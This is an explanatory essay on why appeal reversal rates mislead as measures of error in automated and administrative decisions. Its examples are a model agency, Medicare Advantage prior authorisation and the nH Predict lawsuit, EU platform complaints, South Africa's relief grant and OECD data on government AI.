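Here k is how many times likelier a wrongly treated person is to appeal than someone the agency treated correctly. At the example agency, the odds that a decision is wrong are 600 to 2,660, or about 0.226. Since k is 10, the odds of success are 2.26, which is a reversal rate of 69%. Other error rates would produce the same result:

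| Wrongly treated people are | Error rate behind a 69% reversal rate |
|---|---|
| As likely to appeal as anyone else | 69% |
| 10 times as likely | 18% |
| 40 times as likely | 5% |

The first decisions are terrible in the top row and fairly good in the bottom row, where the people who appeal mostly have strong cases, perhaps because lawyers advised the others not to appeal. The reversal rate alone doesn't show which row an agency is in.

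A high rate of successful appeals can also mean that the appeals process is good at finding the truth. An appellant may bring a payslip that the first officer never saw, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The agency should still ask why the payslip arrived late. If many people say they didn't know it would help, the notice needs rewriting.

A low reversal rate is no more reassuring. If the appeals officers wrongly rejected half of the good appeals, only 30 of the 87 would succeed and the rate would fall to 34%, so the agency would look more accurate because the officers were making more mistakes.

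Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret:

| Change at the example agency | Reversal rate | Wrong decisions left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 540 |
| Officers make half as many wrong decisions | 53% | 270 |
| Appeals become easier, and 40% of wrongly treated people and 10% of the others appeal | 47% | 360 |
| Appeals become harder, and only 2% and 0.1% appeal | 82% | 588 |

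The share of appeals that succeed falls when first decisions improve, but it also falls when more people with weak cases appeal. Managers therefore shouldn't have a target for raising or lowering it. They could raise it by making the appeal form so long that only the people most certain of their case finish it, or lower it by rejecting good appeals.

### Auditing people who never appealed

The agency can find out about the people who didn't appeal by investigating a random sample of their cases. About 3,173 adverse decisions go unappealed each year, and 540 of them, or 17%, are wrong, so the agency should expect to find about 34 mistakes in a sample of 200. If each investigation takes four hours at 40 an hour, the audit costs 32,000.

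Finding 34 mistakes in a sample of 200 would suggest that between about 370 and 700 people are in the same position. Even 370 is more than six times the number who won appeals, so the agency would learn that it can't rely on appeals to correct its mistakes.

The auditors need to talk to recipients and employers. If they only reread the file, they may repeat the first officer's mistake, because the file still contains the misleading wage entry. They should also record how many people they couldn't reach. Suppose they reach 140 of the 200 and find 24 mistakes. They might report an error rate of 17%, but the other 60 may have moved after losing their homes, or stopped opening the agency's letters. The full sample could contain anywhere from 24 to 84 mistakes, depending on how many of those 60 decisions were wrong.

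Planted test cases measure how well officers review files, but an audit also finds real people the agency owes money to. The agency should pay them and then look for what their cases have in common. Suppose the officers missed all 300 wrong flags caused by late wages, so late wages caused about 17 of the 34 mistakes in the audit. The agency can search its records for every similar decision and reopen the files, including those of about 270 people who never appealed.

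Together, the appeals, the audit and the search would correct 60 + 17 + 270 = 347 of the 600 wrong decisions. The audit directly finds few of the people affected, but it gives the agency a reason to search for the rest.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides some of the best public data on appeals. More than half of the people covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for those over 65, are in Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they cover it. The appeals data include all denials, whether made mainly by software or by a doctor, so they can't be used to measure how accurate automated denials are.

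In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

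The number of wrong denials among the 3.6 million depends on who appeals. Assuming every overturned denial was a mistake, about 1.2 million of the 4.1 million denials were wrong if wrongly refused patients are 10 times as likely to appeal as other refused patients, and about 3.3 million were wrong if both groups are equally likely to appeal. Some overturned denials may not have been mistakes, though, because the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, as KFF points out.

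The US health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG) examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help patients recover from illness, injury or surgery after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers overturned 95% of the denials that patients appealed. The Inspector General concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

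The reversal rate is less useful for comparing kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the Inspector General's percentages for two more intensive kinds. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| | Denied | Appealed | Overturned | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 120 | 22 | 21 | 98 |
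| Inpatient rehabilitation | 540 | 167 | 72 | 373 |
| Long-term care hospitals | 650 | 234 | 84 | 416 |

Per 1,000 requests, insurers overturned four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities, and more than four times as many went unappealed. So the lower success rate of appeals about long-term care hospitals, 36%, doesn't show that those denials were sounder.

KFF offers two explanations for the 95%. Insurers may routinely deny nursing care that patients should get. Or they may give in when a patient appeals, because if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. Giving in costs insurers little if few patients appeal.

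The second explanation is hardly a defence. If insurers give in even when the denial was sound, two patients with the same condition get different care because only one of them appealed. If they give in because they expect to lose, they must doubt many of their own denials, including the ones nobody challenges.

Some newer figures fit the idea that outside review matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the following for standard requests to large insurers in 2025:

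| | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Plans on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer. Insurance markets also differ in their patients and treatments, so outside review may explain only part of the gap in their reversal rates. The insurers that deny the most requests have the lowest reversal rates on appeal, so a patient who compared those rates might choose the wrong kind of plan. The change in the Medicare Advantage rate from 81% to 67% in a year may not reflect a real drop, because the newer figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

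Insurers now have to publish these percentages, but not the counts used to calculate them. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. Denial rates can also mislead without those counts. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

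The required figures also cover the time to the first decision, typically about a day, but not the time an appeal takes. According to KFF's summary of the Inspector General's findings, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital, and winning the appeal doesn't make up for the rehabilitation they missed.

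### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of the nursing facility requests in the Inspector General's study. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled their own requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth's own reversal rate was 99.7%.

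UnitedHealth and naviHealth are also defendants in a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* dates the lawsuit to November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used the program to deny care, breaching insurance agreements that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

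The original complaint alleged that the program had an error rate of over 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. This treats the reversal rate as the error rate, which would be correct only if wrongly refused patients were no more likely to appeal than correctly refused ones. The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, the appeals would be very weak evidence about the other 99.8%.

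The court hasn't decided whether the allegations are true. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the program.

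The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company changed its contractor and its software together, so although the timing suggests a link, we can't tell which was responsible. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care. Insurers in general deny far more requests for those kinds of care, so a high denial rate is poor evidence that an algorithm was used.

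The case is moving slowly. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for discovery and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed a late change to UnitedHealth's defence. Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the public still doesn't know how much nH Predict influenced the decisions. Records of what each reviewer saw and changed would be much better evidence of that influence than any reversal rate.

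### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish much of what American insurers can leave out. If a platform removes someone's post or suspends an account, the user can complain to it free of charge for at least six months, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. It must report how many complaints it received, how long it typically took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, so the platform must report how often it carried them out, which directly measures whether users get the relief they were granted.

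Because platforms make so many decisions, the reversal rate can vary widely depending on which decisions are counted in the denominator. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, receives 20,000 complaints and restores 6,000 posts. It has reversed 30% of the decisions users complained about, but only 0.6% of all its removals. If 900,000 of the removed posts were spam from automated accounts, whose owners never complain, all 6,000 reversals came from the other 100,000 posts, a rate of 6%.

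The Act also requires platforms to report a possible error rate for their automated moderation. A platform that based this rate on successful complaints would report 0.6%, but it would be assuming that every removal users didn't contest was correct. It could instead have people check a random sample of removals, with spam counted separately.

Restoring a post doesn't always fully correct the mistake of removing it. If a platform removes a post about an election and restores it three weeks later, after the vote, it can count the complaint as successful even though the post's intended readers didn't see it in time.

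### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In all of these examples, the person at least gets a decision to appeal. In South Africa, some people may have lost a benefit without ever appearing in the records. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, pays 370 rand a month (about US$23). In an article on allAfrica, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and appeals, and often treated the software's decision as final.

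The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The databases were also out of date and full of errors, so they probably showed some unemployed people as having jobs.

The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. Some 16 million received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did by 2022. Not all of the others were wrongly refused, since some may have found work or stopped applying for other reasons. But people without phone or internet access may never have applied, so they would not appear in counts of refusals or appeals, or in a random audit of refusals. To find them, the government would have to survey people who seem entitled to the grant but don't receive it.

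A low reversal rate would also be poor evidence that the refusals were right. Suppose a woman's sister lends her 700 rand, and the software counts the deposit as income and refuses her application. If the appeal only rechecks her bank account, it will find the same deposit and she will be refused again. The appeal can help her only if somebody considers her explanation that the money was a loan.

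The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and by August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so winning in court, like winning a benefits appeal, may not bring relief for some time.

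Few people on 370 rand a month could have brought such a case themselves. A similar problem arose in the Indian state of Telangana. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) reports that a system matching records across databases cancelled 1.86 million food security cards there between 2014 and 2019. Research on India's welfare systems suggests that false matches are concentrated among people with common names, inconsistent spellings or incomplete records. The poorest and least educated were the least able to correct them.

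Johari argues that discrimination and obstacles to appeal make each other worse. People can't challenge a biased decision if they can't find out how it was made, so the bias persists. He also acknowledges that studies like his rely on systems that courts or investigators have already exposed, and may miss others that are equally bad. An agency that studies only its appeals can likewise miss wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

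### What governments measure

Governments could find more of these problems themselves, but few seem to be looking. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital Government Outlook*, reports that 35 of the 36 member countries covered use AI in at least one area of government. Only 10 report measuring the impact of particular uses, 11 audit systems after putting them into service, and 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. The data run to the end of 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States.

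The figure of 10 doesn't match the chapter's own country table, which lists nine countries that have studied a particular use and 20 that have done any impact study, including broader studies of a whole sector, government or society. Even these studies may not be about mistakes. Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, assessed trials of Microsoft's Copilot and got early evidence on productivity and users' experience. A government could do such an assessment well and still not know how many people its software had wrongly refused.

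Counting complaint mechanisms may also understate how well a country corrects wrong decisions. A country without a special channel for complaints about AI may still have benefits tribunals and an ombudsman. But unless those bodies record whether software was involved, officials will have trouble noticing that 50 separate complaints have the same cause.

### Figures an agency should publish

An agency doesn't need a long report to let outsiders judge how well it corrects mistakes. The example agency could publish six figures, broken down by type of case, region and, where the law allows, group:

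| Figure | Example agency | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions and appeals | 3,260 and 87 | People who never applied, or gave up before a decision |
| Successful appeals | 60 of 87 | Mistakes that nobody appealed, and good appeals that failed |
| Average wait, including open appeals | 61 days so far | A few people who have waited far longer |
| Winners who got their arrears within two weeks | 45 of 60 | Losses that arrears don't cover, such as a lost home |
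| Mistakes in a random audit of unappealed decisions | 34 of 200 | Mistakes in the cases of people the auditors couldn't reach |
| Unappealed decisions corrected after a search for a known fault | 270 | Faults that nobody has found yet |
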